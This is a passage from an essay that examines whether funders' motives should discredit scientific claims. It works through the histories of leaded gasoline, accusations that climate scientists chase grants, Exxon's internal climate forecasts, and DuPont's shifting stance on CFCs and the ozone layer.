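The e-cigarette result applies only to quitting. Lindson and colleagues did not detect serious harm, but they had too few cases to tell whether serious health problems were more common with e-cigarettes than with other treatments, and they called for longer and larger studies. On their evidence, the claim that e-cigarettes help people quit counts as right, but the claim that they are safe in the long run is unresolved.

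### Leaded gasoline on trial in 1925

With leaded gasoline, the removal test would have left very little, because for about forty years there was almost no independent research.

In the early 1920s General Motors discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead would stop engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the US Surgeon General asked the company in 1922 whether it had considered public health. Thomas Midgley, the chemist responsible for the additive, replied that the average street would probably be so free of lead that nobody could detect it, but conceded that "no actual experimental data has been taken". General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals, under an agreement that gave the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, the right to approve draft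 reports. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, refused to join the project and said it was "extremely unfortunate" that General Motors was paying for it.

By the time the bureau published its reassuring results in the autumn of 1924, workers who made the additive were hallucinating and dying, some in straitjackets. By one count, between 13 and 15 died at three plants. Critics, including the editor of the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene* and the dean of Harvard Medical School, argued that the bureau had used too few animals and exposed them too briefly. Henderson had objected to the sponsor before the results were in, and his suspicion proved a good guide to the study's weaknesses. But the criticism of the animal tests, rather than his suspicion, gave other people a reason to reject the results.

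In May 1925 the Surgeon General brought the two sides together in Washington for a conference that lasted less than seven hours. The industry's speakers blamed the deaths on careless workers and said that the tiny amounts of lead in exhaust posed no risk to the public. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, pointed out that nobody could control conditions across a whole country the way a factory can inside its walls.

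Emery Hayhurst, of the Ohio Department of Health, told the meeting that 27 months of public use had produced no reported poisonings, and that he was prepared to call the fuel safe. He had also written an unsigned editorial saying the same in the *American Journal of Public Health*. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. A week before the meeting, he had told the Public Health Service privately that he agreed with a colleague who wanted the public to stop using lead, but he feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". He may have believed that the benefits justified the risk, but he told the public that there was no risk. A listener who knew about the consultancy would have had good reason to ask what he was leaving out.

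The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It concluded that there were "no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided that regulations controlled its distribution and use. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to keep studying the question, but the government did not. According to Needleman and Gee, the Ethyl Corporation and General Motors conducted and paid for every study of the additive for the next 40 years.

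### Robert Kehoe and the missing evidence

Much of that money went to Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati who had represented the industry at the 1925 conference. He was Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory at the university that the Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and General Motors had paid for. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998) describes how he built his case.

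Kehoe first measured lead in two groups of workers at the same plant, those who handled the additive and those who did not, and found it in both. Since the second group seemed healthy, he concluded that some lead is normal in the human body and that its presence does not indicate poisoning. Critics at the 1925 conference replied that everyone at the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe eventually accepted that he needed a better comparison and went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from industry or traffic. He found lead there too, and treated this as proof that it was natural.

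He argued from this that lead has a threshold below which the body copes and no harm occurs. He thought people either had lead poisoning, with obvious symptoms, or were unaffected. He concluded that leaded gasoline was safe because it left the public well below the threshold.

Kehoe was right that the village farmers had lead in their bodies, but they ate from pottery that contained it, and he had found lead in the dishes himself. His larger mistake was to assume that what is common must be harmless. A reader could have noticed both flaws in his argument without new data and without knowing who employed him.

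But it would have been much harder to show that he was wrong about the danger. Someone in 1950 who applied the removal test, setting aside everything the lead industry had funded, would have been left with the predictions from 1925 and the long record of lead poisoning among workers and among children who had chewed leaded paint. Hardly anyone outside the industry had studied how small amounts of lead from exhaust affected the public, so the industry could truthfully say that independent scientists had found no harm from it.

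A likelihood ratio shows how little the absence of independent findings of harm meant. Suppose that independent researchers, with almost no money, had only a 5% chance of detecting the harm if it existed. They would then report nothing 95% of the time if leaded gasoline was harmful and, ignoring false alarms, 100% of the time if it was harmless. The ratio is 0.95, which would lower a 50% belief in the danger to 49%. The correct verdict in 1950 was therefore that the danger was unresolved. A suspicious reader could rightly ignore Kehoe, but doing so did little to settle the question.

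Warnings from rival companies would have been biased, but they might have helped fill the gap. Alcohol blends also prevented knock, and their sellers had a strong incentive to look for faults in leaded fuel. But in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded fuel, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe to the health" of motorists and the public.

Needleman fought the lead industry for decades, so his account of Kehoe deserves the same caution as any other interested party's. However, he quotes extensively from a Senate hearing record and from Kehoe's own letters. *Ethyl*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the fuel, also describes early warnings that the industry ignored and scientists it financed.

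### Clair Patterson's clean laboratory

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had not set out to study health. He was measuring traces of lead in minerals to date the Earth. He kept finding far more lead than theory predicted, and traced the excess to contamination of his chemicals, his equipment and the air. He built an ultra-clean laboratory with filtered air and purified water, then measured lead in layers of Greenland ice, tuna from deep water, and mummies buried before the Iron Age.

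In 1965 he published *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*. He argued that scientists were using "normal" to mean both "typical" and "natural". Most people's lead levels were typical but not natural, because human activity had greatly raised them. Needleman puts the increase at 100 times in his 1998 article and at about 600 times in his later chapter with Gee. Either figure means that Kehoe had no unexposed comparison group, in Ohio or in Mexico.

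The journal had asked Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, to review Patterson's paper. He recommended publishing it so that others could see its faults, and wrote that it suggested a "passionate supporter of a cause" rather than a critical investigator. Kehoe was dismissing the warning by questioning Patterson's motives, which was implausible because Patterson had a substantial contract with the American Petroleum Institute and the warning went against his own financial interest. Patterson later wrote that visitors from Ethyl had tried to "buy me out" with research money, and that afterwards he lost both that contract and one with the Public Health Service.

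Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart at a Senate hearing in 1966. Kehoe said lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased since the 1930s, despite the growth in traffic. When the chairman, Senator Edmund Muskie, asked whether he was certain that lead did no harm below the level of obvious poisoning, Kehoe answered that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive". Patterson told the senators that a separate national sampling network had found lead rising in the same city. Its figures were on the back of the page Kehoe had quoted from. Needleman thinks Kehoe's numbers fell because his team had taken more of its early samples at industrial sites.

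Patterson had shown that people were carrying far more lead than their ancestors, but not that it was hurting them. He thought harm was highly probable, and Needleman, who admired him, calls that a "semi-scientific" statement.

The first half of his case passed a good test when refiners began removing lead from gasoline. If Kehoe had been right that people absorb lead mainly from soil, plants and animals, using less of it in fuel should have had little effect on the lead in their blood. Between 1976 and 1980, American refiners cut the amount of lead they put into gasoline by 50%, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. *Lead in petrol* (1990), an article in a World Health Organization journal, describes the two trends as closely correlated. Reductions in lead from other sources, such as the solder in food cans, may also have contributed. Average blood lead among American children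 fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 by the late 1990s.

### The charges against Herbert Needleman

Much of the evidence of harm came from Herbert Needleman, who later wrote the histories. His 1979 study used children's milk teeth to measure how much lead they had absorbed over the years. He collected teeth from more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead had IQs about five points lower on average.

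The industry called a loss of five IQ points insignificant. That is arguable for a single child, but the loss matters a great deal across a population. IQ scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about 2.3% of people score below 70. If everyone's score drops by five points, that proportion rises to about 4.8%, while the proportion above 130 falls from 2.3% to 1%.

Claire Ernhart, a professor at Case Western Reserve University, was one of the study's main critics. Education Week (1992) reported that she had long questioned it and also doubted that very low levels of lead harmed children. In a 1991 complaint to the federal government, she and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused Needleman of manipulating his analysis to exaggerate the danger. Both had been expert witnesses for companies fighting a lawsuit over lead waste, in which Needleman was a witness for the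 government.

The investigation took three years. In March 1994, the federal Office of Research Integrity announced that Needleman's published accounts contained errors but that he was not guilty of scientific misconduct, according to Education Week's *Health Column* (1994). The column also said that investigators believed he had misrepresented his work in several articles. Goodman's *Scientists Exonerated By ORI Report Lingering Wounds* quotes Needleman as saying he had "no original ideas" while the case was pending.

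Dismissing Ernhart because of her work for the companies would repeat the mistake of dismissing Needleman as a campaigner. She kept up her criticism long after the case had ended. In 2005 Bruce Lanphear and colleagues combined seven studies that followed children over time, including one of hers, and found lower IQs in children with more lead in their blood, even at low levels. The dispute that followed was about questions other scientists can check. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, objected that the result might reflect other influences on IQ, such as parents' intelligence and the home environment. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, defended their choice of blood measurement, saying they had settled on their approach in advance with the agreement of the other investigators, who then included Ernhart.

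The misconduct case matters less to the scientific question because the combined analysis did not use Needleman's 1979 data. Its evidence linking lead to IQ would stand even if he had been guilty. The World Health Organization concluded in 2010 that there appears to be no safe level of lead for a developing brain. By that finding, Needleman's warning was right about the danger and Kehoe's threshold was wrong. The charge of misconduct failed, although the complaint did expose real errors.

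### Suspicion and evidence

Studies of people exposed to smoke led the US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences to conclude in 1986 that passive smoking causes disease, and led the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to class it as a cause of cancer in humans in 1992. Proof of what the tobacco companies were doing came later. Whistle-blowers began to circulate the industry's internal documents in the mid-1990s, and millions more became public after a legal settlement in 1998. The documents explain why so many reviews had been reassuring.

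Those bodies considered the industry's arguments. Tobacco companies sent the EPA many comments on its draft report, criticising the choice of studies and the statistics. The agency accepted some of the criticisms and revised the report. Bero, who has spent much of her career exposing the industry's tactics, thinks the revisions improved the report, though the volume of comments probably delayed it.

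For decades, suspicion of Kehoe's motives alone did very little to change opinion about lead. His ties to the industry were known, as he had spoken for it in public in 1925, yet his view of lead prevailed until the late 1960s. Opinion shifted after Patterson produced measurements that did not depend on Kehoe.

Suspicion did help officials decide which evidence to use. In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported finding no evidence of harm from low levels of lead. Kehoe had been one of its consultants, and employees of DuPont and Ethyl had written parts of the draft. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, the EPA chose not to base its health assessment on the report because of such ties. The agency discounted the report but did not treat the ties as proof that low levels of lead were harmful. It still had to make its own case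 for limiting lead, which it did in regulations issued in 1973. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and in 1976 an appeals court upheld the limits.

By then lead was already being phased out of gasoline for a reason unrelated to children's health. General Motors had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters to meet pollution limits. Lead ruins the platinum in these converters, so the company that had put lead into gasoline now needed it removed.

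Distrust of industry research was most useful when it led somebody to pay for independent research. Henderson called for an unbiased investigation before the 1925 conference, and the Surgeon General's committee asked for public funding in 1926. In 1970, the federal government first spent significant money on research into how lead affects children, and Needleman used some of it to study children's teeth.

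## Climate scientists accused of chasing grants

In the arguments over cigarettes and leaded gasoline, the money that raised suspicion was behind the reassurances. With climate change, many people have instead suspected the scientists who gave the warning. Burning coal, oil and gas adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the air, and researchers have published forecasts of the resulting warming since at least 1970. Critics say these researchers have a stake in the answer because governments pay for research into problems that frighten them.

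### Alarm and funding

The climatologist Patrick Michaels made the charge in *Meltdown*, a 2004 book for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. According to the publisher's summary, he argued that making issues compete for federal research money creates "a culture of exaggeration". He used harsher language in *Global Warming's Corrupt Science* (2010), where he compared climate scientists, universities and federal laboratories to lab rats craving cocaine and called them "addicted to the public's money".

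Politicians repeated the charge in cruder form. On 17 August 2011, Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, said while campaigning for president in New Hampshire that a substantial number of scientists had "manipulated data so that they will have dollars rolling into their projects" (Holan and Taylor 2011, *Rick Perry says more and more scientists are questioning global warming*). Perry had doubted climate science for years, but Dawson (2011) reported that the allegation about money was new for him and that Texas climate scientists strongly rejected it. In November 2018, Rick Santorum, a former senator, responded to a federal climate report by telling CNN that many of the scientists were "driven by the money that they receive". HuffPost noted that he offered no evidence. *What's Up With The Endangerment Finding Litigation?* (Menton 2026) continues the charge, referring to a "vast climate grift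 industry".

Richard Lindzen, then a professor of atmospheric science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a much stronger version of the accusation in the *Wall Street Journal* on 12 April 2006. A reader posted the full text in *Open Thread on Lindzen Op-Ed in WSJ* (2006) on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists. Lindzen described a loop in which scientists make ambiguous statements, people with "a vested interest in alarm" exaggerate them, politicians respond by funding more research, and the research produces more statements to exaggerate. He pointed out that federal spending on climate research had grown from a few hundred million dollars before 1990 to $1.7 billion. He also wrote that scientists who dissented had lost grants and that leading journals often refused their papers without review.

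This loop does not require anyone to lie. Researchers who find nothing alarming could struggle to get funding and leave the field, much as tobacco companies could get reassuring reviews by hiring people who already doubted the danger. Lindzen conceded that the world had warmed by about a degree since the late 19th century, that carbon dioxide had risen by about 30%, and that it should contribute to future warming. He disputed how much of the past warming was human-made and whether future warming would be dangerous.

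### What a grant pays for

A scientist at an American university who wants a grant sends a proposal to an agency such as the National Science Foundation, which asks other scientists to review it. If the agency approves the proposal, it pays the university. The money covers graduate students, equipment, computing and a share of the university's running costs. Universities usually pay professors for nine months of the year, and the foundation normally adds no more than two months' salary. Some researchers have no such university salary and depend on grants for their whole income.

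So the motive exists, though it concerns careers more than personal wealth. A professor without grants keeps their job but may lose their laboratory, and a young researcher without grants may lose both. Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, quotes a 2011 article that put tenured professors' pay in the relevant Penn State department at about $120,000. Katharine Hayhoe, who co-wrote the federal report that Santorum attacked, said in an interview quoted in *The Farce That Will Not Die* that its authors received "zero dollars" for it. This answers Santorum well but Lindzen less well, because writing a national report also raises a scientist's standing, which helps to win grants.

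The climate scientists at RealClimate replied to Lindzen that agencies are persuaded to pay for research by continuing uncertainty rather than alarm. They have a point, because a scientist who declares a question settled removes a reason to study it. But they gave no figures either, and a grant applicant can easily call a problem both frightening and poorly understood.

The research results are a better test of bias than either side's theory of incentives. If money biased them, forecasts should have overestimated warming on average, and by more after 1990, when the funding grew. Scientists whose employers stood to lose from warnings about climate change should also have forecast less warming.

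### Fifty years of forecasts

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared old forecasts with what happened next. They looked for papers from before the early 1990s that predicted both temperatures and carbon dioxide levels, and found 11, containing 14 projections. They added one projection from each of the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. They compared these 17 projections with five records of global temperature, from each publication date until 2017 or the end of the projection.

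A projection counted as consistent with the observations if the gap between the two was within the 95% margin of error. Ten of the 17 projections met this standard. Of the other seven, four predicted too much warming and three too little. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least four of the seven would be too warm half the time, so this split is no sign of a bias towards alarm. The comparison also made the models appear about 7% too warm, because they predicted air temperatures everywhere, whereas the records use water temperatures at sea.

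A forecast can fail because the physics is wrong or because people burned more or less fuel than the modeller expected. To separate these, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming by the change in forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, measured in watts per square metre. Doubling carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts, so they calculated:

implied warming from doubled carbon dioxide = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

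On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

The most famous failed forecast is the one James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988. Of his three scenarios, the one he considered most plausible predicted about 54% too much warming. But he had assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because he expected more methane and more of the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Correcting for this by dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so his model was about 21% too sensitive, which is within the margin of error. Hansen's physics therefore holds up, but a politician who relied on the 1988 graph would still have expected too much warming.

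Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than assuming temperatures would not change. The average score was 0.69. A forecast 54% too warm scores a little under 0.5.

Their scores also allow a version of the timing test. The 13 projections from before 1990 average 0.70, and the five since then, including one from 2007 that they analysed separately, average 0.69. All four projections that were significantly too warm were made between 1977 and 1988, before most of the growth in spending that Lindzen complained about. The later projections have had less time to go wrong, so their record is less certain, but the scores don't suggest that more money made forecasts more alarming.

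Gavin Schmidt, a co-author, works at the NASA institute that built Hansen's model, so he has a stake in the result. But the team published its data and code, so anyone who suspects the comparison was skewed can rerun it.

### Exxon's own forecasts

The oil company Exxon had the opposite interest. It began studying climate change in the 1970s. In a 1980 plan, quoted in Supran's (2024) Senate testimony, the company explained that the research mattered because governments might limit the burning of fossil fuels. Exxon paid its scientists, but it would not have profited if they found a danger.

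In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every known projection reported between 1977 and 2003 by scientists at Exxon (ExxonMobil after the 1999 merger). They found 16 in 12 documents, seven of which were internal memos, and tested the projections with Hausfather and colleagues' methods.

| | Academic and government projections | Exxon and ExxonMobil projections |
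|---|---|---|
| Consistent with observed warming | 10 of 17 | 10 of 16 |
| Too warm | 4 | 2 |
| Too cool | 3 | 4 |
| Consistent after correcting for forcing | 14 of 17 | 12 of 16 |
| Average warming predicted per decade | 0.19°C ± 0.03 | 0.20°C ± 0.04 |
| Average skill score | 69% | 67% |

Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the measure and on whether several scenarios in one graph counted separately. The 12 projections from Exxon's models had an average skill score of 72%, slightly better than the 69% average for academic and government projections.

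These figures overstate how independent the two groups were. Exxon's scientists copied four of the 16 projections from outside papers and developed the models behind 11 more with academic co-authors. They apparently made the remaining one alone, in a 1982 briefing that the company marked as proprietary. It scored 82% for skill but narrowly failed the consistency test. A strict removal test therefore leaves far fewer than 16 forecasts. Still, Exxon's managers had strong reasons to want lower warming forecasts, and their staff kept giving them roughly the same forecasts as other scientists did.

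The company's chief executive, Lee Raymond, said publicly in 1999 that climate projections relied on "completely unproven" models or on speculation. But in private its scientists gave their forecasts an uncertainty of about 21%, compared with 16% for the outside researchers, and never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur.

Supran and Oreskes have advised plaintiffs suing oil companies, but their critics have answered the substance of their claims. In *Those Old Oil Company Ads*, Fulmer points out that a summer employee wrote the 1979 Exxon study that warned of dramatic effects before 2050, and that the covering memo stressed "great uncertainty" in the models. He also argues that the company's advertisements were reasonable when they appeared, because scientists were still debating the causes of warming. That is a fair defence of some early advertisements, but it is less convincing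 for those of the 2000s, since the IPCC had reported a human influence on the climate in 1995. Most of the 16 forecasts were also accurate, despite the uncertainty stressed in the memo.

Fulmer also writes that scientists in the 1970s mainly feared global cooling, which would make the later warnings look like a change of fashion. Supran and colleagues cite a survey in which only about 14% of peer-reviewed papers from 1965 to 1977 anticipated cooling. Exxon's scientists sided with the majority in 1977.

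Supporters of the climate warning have also dismissed claims because of the claimants' motives. In 2015, as Physics Today recounts, the *New York Times* reported that Willie Soon, an aerospace engineer who attributed much of the recent warming to the sun, had accepted more than $1.2 million from the fossil-fuel industry and failed to disclose it in most of his papers. That was a good reason to trust his word less, but the sun's output has not risen since about 1980 while temperatures have, which is a better reason to reject his theory. After the report, a Democratic congressman demanded information about the funding of seven researchers, including Roger Pielke Jr. According to The Daily Caller, Pielke supported carbon taxes and federal limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, so suspicion of oil money was a poor guide to his views.

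### A critic recounts the thermometers

All these tests compare forecasts with temperature records, and the best-known records come from government agencies and universities, so a determined sceptic could say that climate scientists were checking their forecasts against their own data. Weather stations move, change instruments and end up surrounded by warm cities, so researchers adjust the readings, and critics suspected that these adjustments created the warming in the records.

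Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, shared some of these doubts. In 2010 he started Berkeley Earth, a project to rebuild the land temperature record. Its first phase cost about $620,000, of which $150,000 came from a foundation run by Charles Koch, an industrialist with large oil interests who had funded groups opposed to climate regulation. Muller's team used about 39,000 stations, several times as many as earlier groups. When a station's readings suddenly jumped, the team split its record in two and treated the parts as separate stations, so they didn't have to decide how large an adjustment to make.

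The Berkeley Earth team found that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9°C in fifty years, close to the earlier estimates. City stations and badly sited thermometers made little difference to the trend. Anthony Watts, a prominent critic of American weather stations, had promised in March 2011 to accept the result even if it proved him wrong. When the result did prove him wrong that October, he objected to the period it covered and to its release before peer review.

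Muller wrote in 2012 that he was a "converted skeptic" and that humans were almost entirely responsible for the warming. "Converted" somewhat overstates the change, and a conversion attracts publicity. He had written in 2003 that carbon dioxide would probably prove to be the greatest pollutant in human history, so he had criticized particular research rather than the whole idea of human-caused warming. His claim about the cause was also weaker than his temperature record because it relied mainly on how well a simple curve based on carbon dioxide and volcanoes fitted the data. Judith Curry, a climate scientist who had worked on the project, found that argument unconvincing, but the temperature record does not depend on it.

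John Christy and Roy Spencer of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, two long-standing critics of climate alarm, produce another temperature record. Their satellite measurements show that the lower atmosphere has warmed by about 0.15°C per decade since 1979. They often emphasise that this is less than most models predict for that layer. Spencer says that US government agencies have paid for all his research. That contradicts Henry Payne of *National Review*, whom Skeptical Science quotes as writing that government and foundation money goes only to research that advances regulation.

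### The hacked emails

Perry's claim that scientists had manipulated their data drew on an episode from November 2009, when someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and published more than 1,000 emails from its Climatic Research Unit. The unit maintains one of the main temperature records. Critics saw the emails as proof of fraud, and The Washington Times (2015) was still writing that they "revealed discussions of scientific fraud and data manipulation".

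In the most notorious email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Scientists use the width and density of old tree rings to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers, but in some northern forests the rings stopped tracking temperature after about 1960 and wrongly suggested a decline in temperature. For the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report, Jones replaced the last decades of tree-ring data with thermometer readings and drew the combined data as one line.

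Several bodies investigated. A House of Commons committee reported in March 2010 that Jones's scientific reputation was intact, but criticised the unit's habit of refusing to share data and methods. In April a panel led by the geologist Lord Oxburgh reported on 11 of the unit's papers. It found no deliberate malpractice, but was surprised that researchers who relied so heavily on statistics had worked so little with professional statisticians.

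The longest inquiry, under the former civil servant Sir Muir Russell, concluded in July 2010 that the scientists' "rigour and honesty" were not in doubt. It also found "a consistent pattern of failing to display the proper degree of openness" and called the 1999 graph misleading because Jones had not explained the splice. Jones had also asked a colleague to delete emails about an IPCC report. Britain's information regulator said the university had mishandled requests for information, but that it was too late to prosecute. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's inspector general found no research misconduct by Michael Mann, another scientist who appeared in the emails.

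The University of East Anglia set up both the Oxburgh and Russell inquiries, which gave critics a reason to distrust them, and the Commons committee later complained of gaps in their work. But critics who believed that Jones had invented the warming could have repeated one of Russell's tests themselves, so it answers their distrust better than any verdict on character. Russell's team downloaded raw station data from public sources, wrote its own program in less than two days, and produced a temperature curve much like the unit's.

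The emails therefore support a charge of secrecy and, for one graph, of misleading presentation, but not Perry's claim that many scientists had falsified their data for money.

### Where the warnings went too far

The accusers have a better case on predictions of particular impacts. In 2007 the IPCC stated that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued. The date came from an environmental group's report, which had taken it from a magazine interview, and it was far too early for ice that thick to melt. A glaciologist had objected before publication. The IPCC withdrew the statement in January 2010, after other glaciologists had traced the error.

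Fulmer cites a 2005 *Guardian* headline reporting a United Nations warning of 50 million environmental refugees by the end of the decade. No such wave of refugees appeared. He also cites the physicist Edward Teller, who told an oil industry meeting in 1959 that a 10% increase in carbon dioxide would be enough to melt the ice cap and submerge New York. The concentration has since risen by over a third, and New York has not been submerged.

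In these cases, as in part of Lindzen's loop, advocates, officials and newspapers spread a weakly supported number because it was frightening. The cases fit his account of the funding less well, since Teller was a nuclear physicist warning an industry that did not want to hear it. Scientists have also underestimated some changes, such as how fast Arctic sea ice would shrink.

Researchers have sometimes exaggerated in more technical ways. Most of the old projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked overestimated atmospheric carbon dioxide, by as much as 40 parts per million. Later studies often presented a scenario with extremely high coal use as "business as usual", and some of the newest models project warming that is too fast. Hausfather himself pointed out both problems in *Nature*, in 2020 and 2022. If alarm won funding, publishing these criticisms would have hurt a climate scientist's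 chances of getting it.

Hansen's colleagues had also corrected him publicly. In 1989 *Science* reported that none of the leading greenhouse researchers at one meeting agreed that he could link the warming to human activity with "high confidence". They accepted that the greenhouse effect was real but thought he had gone beyond the evidence. Hansen was right about the cause, but he had spoken too soon.

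The accusers' forecasts can be tested in the same way. Publishers Weekly's review of the 2004 book *Meltdown* notes that Michaels accepted human-caused warming but expected it to be modest. In 1999, according to Skeptical Science, he offered to bet that satellites would show statistically significant cooling over the ten years to the end of 2007, but they showed no such cooling. Media Matters' *CNN keeps letting guests and paid commentators lie about climate scientists* notes that Santorum had himself benefited from fossil-fuel money. That money is no more a reason to reject his claim than a research grant is to reject Hansen's.

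On the scale used for past disputes, the climate warning was right about the danger, mostly right about the size of the warming, and only partly right about particular impacts. How fast and by what means to cut emissions is a separate question that depends on costs and alternatives as well as physics. For instance, Fulmer's complaint that corn ethanol often made matters worse could be correct even if every temperature forecast had been perfect.

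### The fight over the endangerment finding

In the United States, the dispute became a legal one. In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" was the legal basis for limiting those emissions. In July 2025 the agency proposed to withdraw it, and on the same day the Department of Energy published a report questioning how harmful the gases are.

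Chris Wright, the energy secretary and a former head of an oil services company, had chosen five people to write the report: Christy, Curry, Spencer, the physicist Steven Koonin and the economist Ross McKitrick. They agreed that carbon dioxide warms the planet. But they argued that many models exaggerate warming, that it will do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that the direct effect of American emission cuts on the climate would be too small to detect.

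Many opponents made the obvious point that a government hostile to climate regulation had picked five critics of mainstream climate science. More usefully, more than 85 scientists published a reply of over 400 pages in September 2025 that went through the report's claims and sources chapter by chapter. They accused it of selective quotation and basic errors. Hausfather complained that the report had used a chart from the supplement to his 2020 paper, showing that old models overestimated future carbon dioxide, but left out the paper's main finding that those models had predicted warming well. The chart was accurate, so a reader could discover the problem only by looking up the paper. Later in September, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the 2009 finding had been accurate and that stronger evidence now supported it.

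The EPA withdrew the finding anyway, on 12 February 2026. The same rule abolished federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles from 20 April (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). By then the Energy Department had disbanded its group of five, and a federal court had found that the group had broken transparency laws. The agency mainly argued that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to regulate vehicles for the sake of the global climate, and also that doing so would be futile. The states and groups challenging the repeal say in a motion that the agency first based its futility argument on the Energy Department report, then replaced the report with a new analysis in the final rule (quoted in Menton, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*). Neither argument depends on scientists having chased grants, so the repeal is hard to attribute to that accusation.

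The case has moved slowly. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), published on Watts Up With That?, the blog Watts founded, complained in August that the court still had no timetable for the main arguments six months after the first challenge. Menton (2026), in *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, suspects the judges of waiting for a new president, another accusation of motive. The challenge was still pending on 19 November, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). If the judges decide it on the limits of the agency's legal authority, they may never rule on whether the gases are dangerous.

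## CFC producers: from denial to backing a ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are synthetic gases that once cooled most refrigerators and propelled the spray from aerosol cans. From 1974 the American chemical company DuPont, their largest producer, told governments that it was too early to restrict them. In 1986 it began to support international limits, and in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Critics accused it of acting for profit both when it reassured the public and when it joined the warnings about CFCs.

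### The ozone theory and DuPont's promise

Thomas Midgley, the chemist responsible for leaded gasoline, led the development of CFCs at General Motors' laboratories in the 1920s. CFCs do not burn, are not toxic and barely react with anything, so they were much safer than earlier refrigerants. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of them in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there.

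In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where the ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light. The light splits the CFCs and frees chlorine atoms, which then destroy ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). The chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine, which can repeat the process. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

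*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the response of DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. With other producers, DuPont put $3–5 million into academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It also warned that industries using CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the economy and employed 200,000 Americans.

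DuPont also made a promise in a *New York Times* advertisement of 30 June 1975. If reputable evidence showed a health hazard from ozone loss, the company said, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace campaign sheet, quotes the advertisement and reports that two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". That remark is second-hand and hard to reconcile with Maxwell and Briscoe's portrait of the chairman, Irving Shapiro, who thought it counterproductive for the industry to fight regulators. The promise is better attested, since Maxwell and Briscoe quote a similar version from *Physics Today*.

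DuPont failed to prevent the first restrictions on CFCs. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, stopped using them in its aerosols. Other companies followed, and in 1977 Congress voted to ban CFCs from aerosols. After the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16% loss of ozone, the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the limits to other uses. DuPont helped organise a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose the proposal. Independent estimates of ozone loss then fell, and by 1983 the Academy expected only 2–4%. By then the Reagan administration did not want new rules, and DuPont had stopped its research on substitutes.

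People who suspected DuPont of playing down the danger to protect its sales were right that it had a motive, but the motive may have been smaller than they imagined. CFCs brought in only 2.2% of the company's revenue in 1986, according to Dugoua (2023) in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*. The warning also passes the removal test, because Molina and Rowland's chemistry and the Academy's reports remain when the producers' claims are set aside. Critics of leaded gasoline, by contrast, had almost no independent research.

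But a listener who took DuPont's reassurances as a sign that ozone loss must be large would have assumed much more loss than the best independent estimate of 1983. DuPont had also said in 1979 that nobody had ever detected ozone depletion. That was accurate but not very reassuring, because the theory predicted a slow decline that would have been hard to detect so early.

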